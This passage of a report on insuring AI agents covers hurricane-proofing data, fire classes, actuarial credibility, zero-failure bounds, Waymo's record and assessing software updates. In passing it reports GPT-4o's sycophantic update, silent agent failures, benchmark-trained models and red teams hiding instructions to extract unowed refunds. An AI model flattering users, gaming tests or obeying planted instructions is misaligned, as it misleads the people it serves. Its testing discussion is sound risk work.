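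Roof houses had 73% fewer claims than their neighbours and Gold houses had 76% fewer. The study gives no margins of error, but if every house is treated as an independent observation, the number of claims implies a range of about 65% to 79% for Roof houses. The real uncertainty is larger because all the houses went through the same storm. The reductions in claim size, 15% for Roof and 24% for Gold, are even less certain because they are based on far fewer houses and a few expensive claims can change an average a lot.

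Comparing neighbouring houses controls for weather but not for roof age. The first FORTIFIED houses were only about ten years old when Sally hit, and the researchers left the effect of roof age for later work. The houses they had set aside, which were built to a copy of the Roof standard but without IBHS's inspection, also had fairly new roofs. These houses had only 34% fewer claims than their conventional neighbours, and their average claim was larger, so their loss ratio was just 7% better. New shingles alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 73%.

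The same comparison is the best evidence that the designation identifies good construction. The written requirements were equivalent, and the only difference the researchers could identify was that FORTIFIED's evaluators check every detail, while local code officials may not see them all. But the pattern didn't hold for Gold. Houses built to a copy of the Gold standard had 66% fewer claims than their neighbours and a 71% better loss ratio, about as good as designated Gold houses. The researchers could not explain why inspection seemed to matter for one level and not the other. The copied Gold group had only 460 houses and 27 claims, so chance could account for some of the difference between the levels.

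The data from Sally also couldn't show whether Gold reduces losses more than Roof. Gold's stronger walls and connections should matter most in gusts above 104 knots, but few houses in the sample faced such winds. The researchers excluded Silver because they had only 114 Silver houses.

The study is not fully independent. IBHS gave technical support, and the insurance department that co-wrote it also promotes FORTIFIED with grants and compulsory discounts. Before the department asked for the data, insurers had told it that the roofs had done well. Two outside academics reviewed earlier drafts.

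According to the Oklahoma Insurance Department, the study's lead researcher, Lars Powell, said the results match laboratory tests and models. He is roughly right about the direction, but the reductions were larger than the 20% to 50% the models had predicted for hurricane wind losses. Even with tree damage included, average losses were 62% lower for Roof houses and 77% lower for Gold houses than for conventional ones. One storm can easily differ from a long-run average, so the models don't necessarily underestimate the reduction.

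### Fire protection classes and industrial sites

There is less published evidence on fire classes. ISO's *How prepared is your local fire department* states that fire losses per $1,000 of insured property are at least twice as high in communities with the worst classes as in those with the best. ISO owns the scheme, and its figure compares only the best and worst classes.

The middle of the scale may be less informative. *Fire Protection Classification of Homeowners Insurance* (1996), an actuarial paper, found that ISO's classes separated protected communities from unprotected ones well, but sorted the protected communities by losses less effectively. It proposed using actual fire losses together with engineering studies to classify communities.

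ISO has since used loss data to correct part of the scale. It used to put many properties in Class 9 because they were more than 1,000 feet from a water source, even if they were close to a good fire station. According to ISO's *Insurers' Report*, the company examined losses in communities of different sizes and added split classes where losses were lower than the old grades implied. Verisk proposed July 2014 as the starting date for the revised structure, which includes classes such as Napoleon's 6Y.

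A town's class also can't distinguish a well-protected building from a badly protected one next door. Carrier Management's *Property-Level Fire Protection Analytics*, an article sponsored by Verisk, uses this point to argue for more detailed data on each property.

FM could run the most direct test for industrial sites, because it has the inspection reports and claims needed to compare losses at plants that followed its recommendations with losses at plants that didn't. Outsiders couldn't check the comparison without FM's private records. They would also need to know whether the plants that followed the advice already had better managers, who might prevent fires in other ways too.

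### Whether discounts match the reduction in losses

If discounts exactly matched the reduction in expected losses, rated and unrated property would have the same loss ratio over the long run. Alabama's compulsory discounts take 20% to 50% off the wind part of the premium, depending on the FORTIFIED level and the age of the roof. In Sally, rated houses still had much lower loss ratios than unrated ones. Among the matched houses, Roof owners paid 15% less in total premium than their neighbours but had 76% lower losses. Gold owners paid 42% less and had 81% lower losses.

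This doesn't prove that the discounts are too small. A premium pays for fires, thefts and office costs as well as hurricanes, and it has to cover the years between storms. To set the right discount, an insurer needs the average reduction over many storms of different strengths, and Sally was only one storm.

The fire discounts raise a similar problem. *Importance of Insurance Ratings*, from MTAS, an advisory service for Tennessee's towns, gives rough guideline premiums in which a Class 1 owner pays 53 cents for every dollar a Class 10 owner pays. The Class 10 premium is therefore about 1.9 times as high, close to ISO's figure of at least twice the losses. But the guideline also sets the Class 2 premium at 55 cents, and ISO's figure doesn't show that the gap between the top two classes should be two cents.

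### Why the evidence took so long

ISO began grading building codes in 1995, but the Florida study of those grades did not appear until 2017. It required enough graded towns, then enough hurricanes, then years of claims. Evaluating FORTIFIED also took many years. Builders put up the first FORTIFIED houses around 2010, Hurricane Sally was the first to hit a large number of them, and the results appeared almost five years after the storm.

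Getting the data caused much of the final delay. Insurers had seen good results soon after Sally, but most of their figures were private. In July 2024 the state ordered every insurer covering homes in the area to report 29 items on each policy, and promised to keep the answers confidential. Insurers warned that they would have to collect some of the items by hand, so the state limited the request to houses south of Interstate 10. Even then, some insurers identified tree damage by searching their claim files for the word "tree".

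## What a short or empty loss record can show

Insurers often have to price risks with short loss records, and they have formulas for how much weight to give each record. AI agents have so few recorded losses that the weight is close to zero. A record with no losses can still rule out high failure rates, but ruling out low ones often takes more use than one version gets.

### How much weight a short record gets

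Actuaries combine an insured party's own record with the average of its group:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is the credibility of the party's own record, a weight from 0 to 1. The classical rule sets it at

Z = √(claims / 1,082)

with a maximum of 1. The number 1,082 comes from a choice about precision. If claims are independent, a count of about 1,082 has a 90% chance of landing within 5% of its expected value. Actuaries treat that as precise enough to ignore the group.

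A record with ten claims gets a weight of √(10/1,082), or about 0.10, so 90% of the estimate comes from other people's losses. A record with no claims gets a weight of zero, whether the agent has done a hundred tasks or a hundred million. Actuaries can avoid this oddity by using the expected number of claims instead of the actual number, but they need a group average to calculate it.

The Bühlmann rule of 1967 counts exposure instead of claims:

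Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the amount of exposure, and K is the random variation within one party's record divided by the variation between the parties' true rates. When n equals K, the party's own record gets half the weight. If the parties' true rates are similar, K is large and the group average gets most of the weight.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a version of this rule to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. The data were 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, with mileage estimated from the company's published totals. In the table, the classical weights follow from the crash counts and the other figures are Jang's:

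| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Classical weight | Bühlmann weight | Blended rate (Bühlmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The Bühlmann weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin has the worst crash rate, but it has so few miles that its estimate ends up close to the group average of 5.59. Phoenix gets the most weight because it has the most miles, even though it had fewer crashes than San Francisco or Los Angeles. A clean record counts under this rule because miles add weight even when there are no crashes.

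An insurer needs a group average to use either rule for an AI agent, and nobody has a reliable one yet. Bühlmann's rule also needs K, which depends on how much agents really differ, and estimating those differences takes loss records from many agents.

It is also unclear which agents belong in the same group. Even Waymo's cities, where one company does the same job, were too different to treat as one. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, a model that treated all cities as identical did far worse than models that let them differ. For Miami, which the study treated as a new city, the predicted rate ranged from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

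### What zero failures can rule out

An operator with no losses and no group average can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen request from its real use. The chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

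(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 requests without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, but that claim would require a view about the system formed before the test.

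Suppose an agent handles 50,000 tasks a day, and its operator wants to show that it makes a serious mistake less than once in a million tasks. That takes 3 million tasks without a serious mistake, or 60 days. But if a new version arrives every 30 days and the count restarts, each version handles only 1.5 million tasks, and the operator can show at best that its rate of serious mistakes is below two in a million. Even after ten years without a serious mistake, the operator could not show a lower rate for the version in use.

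Good systems often fail this test too. If the agent makes one serious mistake per 2 million tasks, half the target rate, it still has a 78% chance of making at least one during the 3 million tasks. After one mistake, the operator needs about 95 days in total instead of 60, and the agent must not make a second mistake in that time.

The rule of three also assumes that tasks are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, that the tasks resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. The last assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong output. If the operator notices only one serious mistake in four, 3 million apparently clean tasks give an upper bound of four in a million instead of one in a million.

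### Older results on the limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculated that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for some time without failure, should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failure. For even odds of a billion more hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy.

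Prior confidence helps only if it is strong. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. In one version, a perfect test raises the observer's confidence only from 46% to 50%.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was about 22 times the average time between failures. By 130 failures, it was about 70 times the average. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

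This is the argument for restarting the count with each version. Consecutive versions usually have a lot in common, so restarting discards evidence, but an operator who wants to keep some of that evidence has to justify its assumptions about how the versions are related.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many test miles driverless cars would need to demonstrate their safety. American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the rule of three, a driverless fleet needs roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than those drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may aim for a safer target of one fatal event per 10 billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event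 to verify.

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion was to design the system around the software so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. An operator can similarly rely less on an AI agent by removing its permission to make large payments.

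### Waymo's record

Waymo has built up a convincing safety record even though its software keeps changing. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
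|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo says its newer figures use the same methods.

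Insurance claims are closer to what an insurer pays for. Jang summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. There were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars in the same areas. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, though Waymo describes this comparison as still in peer review. The 92% reduction is uncertain because it rests on only two injury claims. If human drivers would have had about 25, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 71% to 99%.

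Under the classical rule, Waymo's three serious crashes would get a weight of only 0.05. The record is still strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because showing that a rate is below a known baseline takes much less data than measuring it to within 5%. Human drivers would have had 58 such crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

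AI agents mostly lack such a baseline. Police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, but few firms publish how often their employees pay the wrong supplier.

Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The human rate of injury crashes is less certain because Waymo raises it to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

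*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than using mileage, and its results point the same way. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the record doesn't show how they would perform elsewhere.

### What pooling across versions assumes

The 271 million miles come from many software releases. The pooled crash rate averages those releases, weighted by miles, so it describes the current release only if that release is about as safe as the earlier ones.

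Suppose a new release had driven 10 million of the 271 million miles and doubled the rate of injury crashes. The pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.70 crashes per million miles, a change too small to notice. The release's own record would show about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, enough to raise suspicion. If serious crashes also doubled, their expected number would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, so there would most likely still be none.

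Outsiders cannot use public data to check individual releases. Jang found only three version labels in the crash reports, and about 99% of crashes had the same label.

The pooled record may still be informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles than with human drivers. The figure for the whole record is similar, at 82%, and those early miles make up less than 3% of the total. This suggests that years of updates did not make the cars much worse, although the cities and the method of comparison also changed. Waymo also evaluates each release before it goes on the road, and uses that evaluation, not the crash record, to decide whether the release is safe enough.

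Zhao and colleagues offer another possible justification. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a stop, which catches most dangerous failures and doesn't change when the driving software does. The overall failure rate could then stay roughly constant. They accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software can fail in ways the subsystem doesn't catch.

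These arguments are weaker for AI agents, whose jobs often change along with the software. A new Waymo release still drives on much the same streets as the old one, but a new version of an office agent may get access to the company's bank account.

### Why customers of one model are not separate trials

A provider with thousands of customers can pool their records to bound the rate of mistakes that happen independently at each firm. If 1,000 firms each run 3,000 tasks without a failure, the total is 3 million, enough to put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. Pooling doesn't work for defects in the foundation model that all the firms use.

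Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year, however the losses are related, but everything else differs:

| | Independent losses | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely result in a year | About 10 losses | No losses (99% chance) |
| Chance of more than 20 losses in a year | About 0.2% | 1% |
| Cost in a bad year | Little more than $20 million | $1 billion |
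| Record after ten years | About 100 losses | Probably empty (90% chance) |

The shared defect is like the faulty valve in all 1,000 warehouses: even ten clean years are weak evidence that the risk is small.

Adding customers doesn't solve this, because exposure to shared defects is better measured in model updates than in tasks. If a provider has released 12 updates and none had a serious defect, the upper bound on the chance of one in the next update is still about 22%. With more customers, someone is more likely to find a defect that only rare requests trigger, but they are all testing the same 12 updates.

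Shared defects have already occurred. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it so sycophantic that it reinforced people's delusions. Trout and colleagues also describe a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data. Security researchers, not attackers, found most of the known flaws of this kind.

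Trout and colleagues say the damage is limited because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most developers of AI products keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps less when the first model gives wrong answers that look right than when it has an outage everyone can see, because nobody knows to switch.

Models from different providers may also make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that one would work when another failed. The combination was more reliable than a single program, but much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

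For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider. Policyholders would then have to bear those losses themselves or recover them from the provider.

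## How far evidence from one version supports the next

After an update, an operator can treat the old record of clean tasks as partial evidence for the new version, rather than discarding it or pooling it with the new record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, counts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. They suggest this may be too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

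These three and several colleagues, many of them at City, University of London, have developed a compromise. An assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, then calculates how much the old version's record supports the new one. That support is often weak, because doubt about the update can matter more than the old version's failure rate.

### Starting from a few beliefs

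In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Test results then shift the probabilities towards the rates that fit them best. This prior is hard to justify. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 requests, but hardly anyone can defend a probability for every rate between zero and one.

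With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, update each one with the test results, and report the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the assessor has only the 90% belief. Before any tests, the worst prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on an agent that fails every time. The expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then just over 10%.

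After 1,000 clean requests, the agent can't be one that always fails. The worst case for the remaining 10% of probability is now an agent that fails about once in 880 requests. That failure rate is high enough to matter, but an agent with it still had a 32% chance of passing all 1,000. The expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) falls to about 1.4 in 10,000.

The answer is conservative only relative to the beliefs, data and statistical model behind it, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the assessor had no good reason to be 90% sure, the answer may be far too optimistic.

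### When the new version is probably no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended CBI to software that replaces an older system. In their simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system's pfd is p and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as bad as the old one with probability c and fails every time with probability 1 − c:

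expected pfd ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

If p is 0.0001 and c is 0.99, the two parts of the bound are 0.000099 and 0.01. They add up to about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times the old system's pfd, and almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt. A flawless old system would lower the bound only to 0.01, whereas raising c to 0.999 would lower it to about 0.0011.

Doubt can dominate the estimated risk even if a bad update would fail on only some requests. Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models of which 90% have an accident at most once in 10 million flights and 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. The 10% is only an illustration, but certified systems do sometimes turn out to be unsafe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and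 Fukushima as examples.

Testing the new system quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities. In another of Littlewood and colleagues' scenarios, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001. These are the worst-case expected pfds for the new system after different numbers of tests without failure:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
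|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ten tests help a great deal, but no number of tests brings the result below 0.001. The assessor said only that the old system's pfd was at most 0.001, so the worst prior puts the old system at exactly 0.001 and the new one no lower.

The assessor can get below this floor by also estimating the chance that the old system has no faults. If that chance is 50%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the expected probability of failure on demand down to 0.000037. A 50% chance of having no faults could be reasonable for simple software that shuts down a reactor, but hardly for a language model.

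For AI, it is more realistic to use a full distribution for the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Littlewood and colleagues try one with an average of 0.001. With 90% confidence in the new system, the result can't be lower than 0.000105, a value that the old system's pfd had only a 10% chance of being below. With 99% confidence, the lower limit is about ten times smaller.

### Why the old version's distribution is too optimistic

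An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might use the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this prior becomes optimistic once the new version starts passing tests, even though it gives the new version no credit for being better.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 requests. The update leaves a perfect version alone and turns a bad one into one that fails once in 1,000 requests, so the new version can't be worse. Both then pass 1,000 tests:

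| | Expected pfd before tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Using the old version's distribution | 0.005 | 0.0000004 |
| Using the new version's real distribution | 0.0005 | 0.00027 |

If a version is either perfect or fails once in 100 requests, passing 1,000 tests practically proves that it is perfect, because a version that fails that often almost never passes them all. If an update reduces the faulty version's failure rate to once in 1,000 requests, its faults become harder to find. It then passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the same result is much weaker evidence that the updated version is perfect.

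The effect is smaller in Littlewood and colleagues' own example. After 100,000 tests without a failure, reusing the old distribution gives about 9 failures per million requests, while the worst case is 26 per million.

### When a longer record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues instead ask how confident an assessor can be that the new version's failure rate is below a target. Their example is a driverless car that should have fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a fatal event. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target needs only 75.5 million.

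Now suppose the car changes. The assessor is 90% sure that it was a hundred times safer than the target before the change, equally sure that it is afterwards, and 95% sure that the change did not make it worse. Salako and colleagues' formula gives these worst-case results before the changed car has driven at all:

| Miles without a fatal event before the change | Confidence that the changed car meets the target |
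|---|---|
| Hardly any | 89.5% |
| 75.5 million | 92.0% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 7.55 billion | 88.9% |
| 100 billion | 0.1% |

Miles driven by the old car without a fatal event raise confidence in the new car up to 460 million miles, then lower it. The assessor allowed a 5% chance that the change made the car worse, but did not specify under what conditions. In the worst case, the change makes the car worse only if the old car was almost perfect, and the new car then just misses the target. This case becomes more likely the longer the old car drives without a fatal event.

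Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief absurd. They propose that the assessor check whether the evidence justifies another belief that rules it out, for example that the change is just as likely to help a very good car as a mediocre one. Different ways of stating "no worse" can produce quite different results, and they warn against picking the most favourable one. A company that pays for its own rating would have a reason to pick the most favourable version.

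Failure-free tests of the new version can also lower confidence in it if they aren't independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that this eventually happens when the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system. A long run without failure may just mean that conditions stayed easy, as when an agent handles a thousand nearly identical invoices.

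### A driverless car in a new season

In a recent calculation for driverless cars, a driving record from earlier conditions was worth roughly an eighth as much as new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and must now drive in spring and summer. Difficult situations such as rain or glare made up 14% of its driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The researchers therefore assumed 90% confidence that the car would be no less safe in the warmer months, though the two percentages don't determine that figure.

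They measured experience in scenarios, which are short driving situations, and set a target of at most one failure per 1,000. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new season, the worst-case confidence that the car met the target was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raised it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more from the new season would have. Each further old-season scenario would raise it by less.

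The car's software stayed the same throughout, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. The car is comparable to an AI agent that moves from one customer to another, but not to an agent with a new foundation model, whose answers to familiar requests can change too.

### Widening deployment in stages

Companies often run a new system on a small scale first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, formalize this practice by using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate a lower bound on the chance that the system gets through a limited amount of further use without failure. Each stage without a failure raises the bound, which justifies a larger next stage.

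Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a new version will never make a serious mistake while it is in service, and has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance of a serious mistake in the first 1,000 tasks. If those go well, the chance for the next 1,000 is at most 2.6%. The same limit applies to each later stage that doubles the total number of tasks, so the next stages can be 2,000 tasks, then 4,000. Going straight from 1,000 tasks to a total of 10,000 would raise the limit to about 7%.

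Releasing a version in small stages limits how many customers a bad version reaches before it fails. It doesn't make a bad version any safer, and the chance of a serious mistake over the version's whole life is still up to 10%. Small stages only help if the early tasks resemble the later ones and somebody notices the failures. The operator also has to keep the version unchanged as its use expands, or start again with a small stage.

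### Records that don't separate kinds of failure

Operators may also weaken their evidence by recording too little about each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a driverless car's safety monitor, which can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. It compares assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that something went wrong.

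An assessor who ignores the kind of failure and one who takes it into account get the same result when there are no failures. But if a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake, the first assessor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while the second needs about 10 trillion.

If the second assessor allows that a good monitor might never miss a hazard, they can't regain confidence after a single miss, because in the worst case only a bad monitor could have made that mistake. An AI operator's log would likewise not show which kind of failure had occurred if it counted a leaked file and a needless refusal as one failure each.

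### What could justify confidence in an AI update

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had given c a numerical value. They suggest that a programmer who fixes a bug is more likely to improve the software than to make it worse, so 0.5 would be a cautious value. Before testing, a value of 0.5 gives an expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at least 0.5, which is too high to be useful.

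Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system justifies a much higher c, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have, unless the check itself causes failures. The same argument works for an AI agent when the operator adds a filter on outgoing messages or removes the permission to make payments. It doesn't work when the provider retrains the foundation model, because any of its answers can change.

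Successive language models have got worse in some ways while improving in others. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered 59% of factual questions about people correctly in one test, up from 47% for its predecessor, o1, but that the rate of made-up answers rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. Whether o3 was "no worse" than o1 depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

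Tests can also miss the behaviour that gets worse. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release checks for the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 included no specific test for sycophancy. High scores on the existing tests would not have justified a high c for that behaviour.

A better model can make the whole product less safe. In simulations of a driverless car with a separate safety monitor, further training sometimes made the driving software safer but the car less safe, because the monitor became less effective. An AI product with a filter designed around its old model's mistakes could have the same problem.

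A single failure rate can hide such trade-offs. Suppose an agent leaks one confidential file and makes nine wrong payments per million tasks. An update cuts wrong payments to three but raises leaks to four, so total failures fall from ten to seven. If a leak costs $1 million and a wrong payment $10,000, the expected loss per million tasks rises from $1.09 million to $4.03 million. An insurer would need a separate c for each serious kind of harm, or one for the total cost.

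Salako and colleagues recommend basing c on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. An AI provider would need to check each update against the version before it. By the same calculation as for shared defects, 12 updates in a row that were no worse than their predecessors support a c of only about 0.78. Supporting the 0.99 in the earlier example would take about 300 such updates, or 25 years at one update a month.

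## Using test results in place of loss data

An insurer can't wait 25 years to learn how often updates make a product worse. Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, described two alternatives at a panel covered by The Royal Gazette. Insurers can try to use lawsuits to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are, or they can "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

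Tests can give a rough failure rate for the current version of an AI system. They provide much less information about what a failure costs, and even the failure rate can be badly wrong if the tests don't resemble real use.

### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test, which inform different parts of the expected loss:

| Test | What the testers do | What it informs |
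|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give many models the same standard tasks | Rough comparisons between models |
| Performance evaluation | Run the deployed product on tasks like its real ones | Frequency |
| Red teaming | Try to make the product fail | The worst severity |
| Chaos testing | Break one part on purpose and watch the others | How far a failure spreads |

A performance evaluation of a customer-service agent might run several thousand typical conversations and count how often the agent promises a refund that the company doesn't owe. A red team would try to talk the agent into such a refund, or hide instructions in a document that it reads. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations for red-teaming, because an agent that refuses the first request may agree to the tenth.

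Chaos testing, or deliberate fault injection, comes from companies such as Netflix and Amazon, which break parts of their own systems to see how the rest respond. In a product made of several agents, testers might feed false data from one agent to the others, which may flag the error or pass it on until it reaches a customer. The results mostly help estimate the severity of losses, since an error that stays inside one agent costs less than one that spreads.

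*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. Red teaming therefore doesn't measure frequency. If a red team causes a failure in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 30% of customers will cause one.

The worst harm a red team causes is only a minimum for the worst possible harm, because a more skilled team might cause more. Red teaming therefore can't strictly establish the upper end of severity, although Trout and colleagues say it can. Permissions set a firmer limit. If the payment software rejects any refund above $500, no attacker can get a larger one by manipulating the agent.

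### Gallagher Re's objection to benchmarks

In June 2026 Gallagher Re published a report arguing that current ways of evaluating AI models are not fit for underwriting, the work of deciding whom to insure and on what terms. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the report calls benchmarks "not designed to predict real-world loss" and lists five problems:

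- Models with high scores can still invent facts, make inconsistent decisions or misread instructions.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Optimising for the same narrow tests makes models more alike, so insurers' risks become more concentrated.
- Benchmarks don't measure whether many insured firms could suffer the same failure at once.
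- Users can give a deployed system practically unlimited kinds of input.

Many scores are also too close to the maximum to separate good risks from bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. An insurer couldn't work out from even a perfect programming score how often a customer-service agent promises the wrong refund.

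The report's author, Ed Pocock, also objects to restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes his view that insurers without independent access would charge for uncertainty instead of actual risk.

Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments, useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends but less useful for pricing a particular product. They propose testing the insured system itself. An industry-wide table of losses would average different products together and describe their older versions, whereas a test measures one product as it is now. A test still doesn't cover updates made after it.

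Gallagher Re similarly recommends testing with realistic inputs and adversarial scenarios, and continuing to test as models change (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). The objection is therefore strong against pricing from published benchmark scores but much weaker against performance evaluations. However, even thorough testing of one customer's product doesn't show whether many other customers' products will fail at the same time.

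### A premium formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for turning such evidence into a price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three factors multiply to the expected loss:

- Severity is the average cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, with or without AI, and use red teaming to suggest how bad the worst cases could be.
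- Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, which performance evaluations can estimate until there are enough loss records.
- Exposure is the amount of use, for instance the number of conversations a year.

The next three adjust the expected loss up or down:

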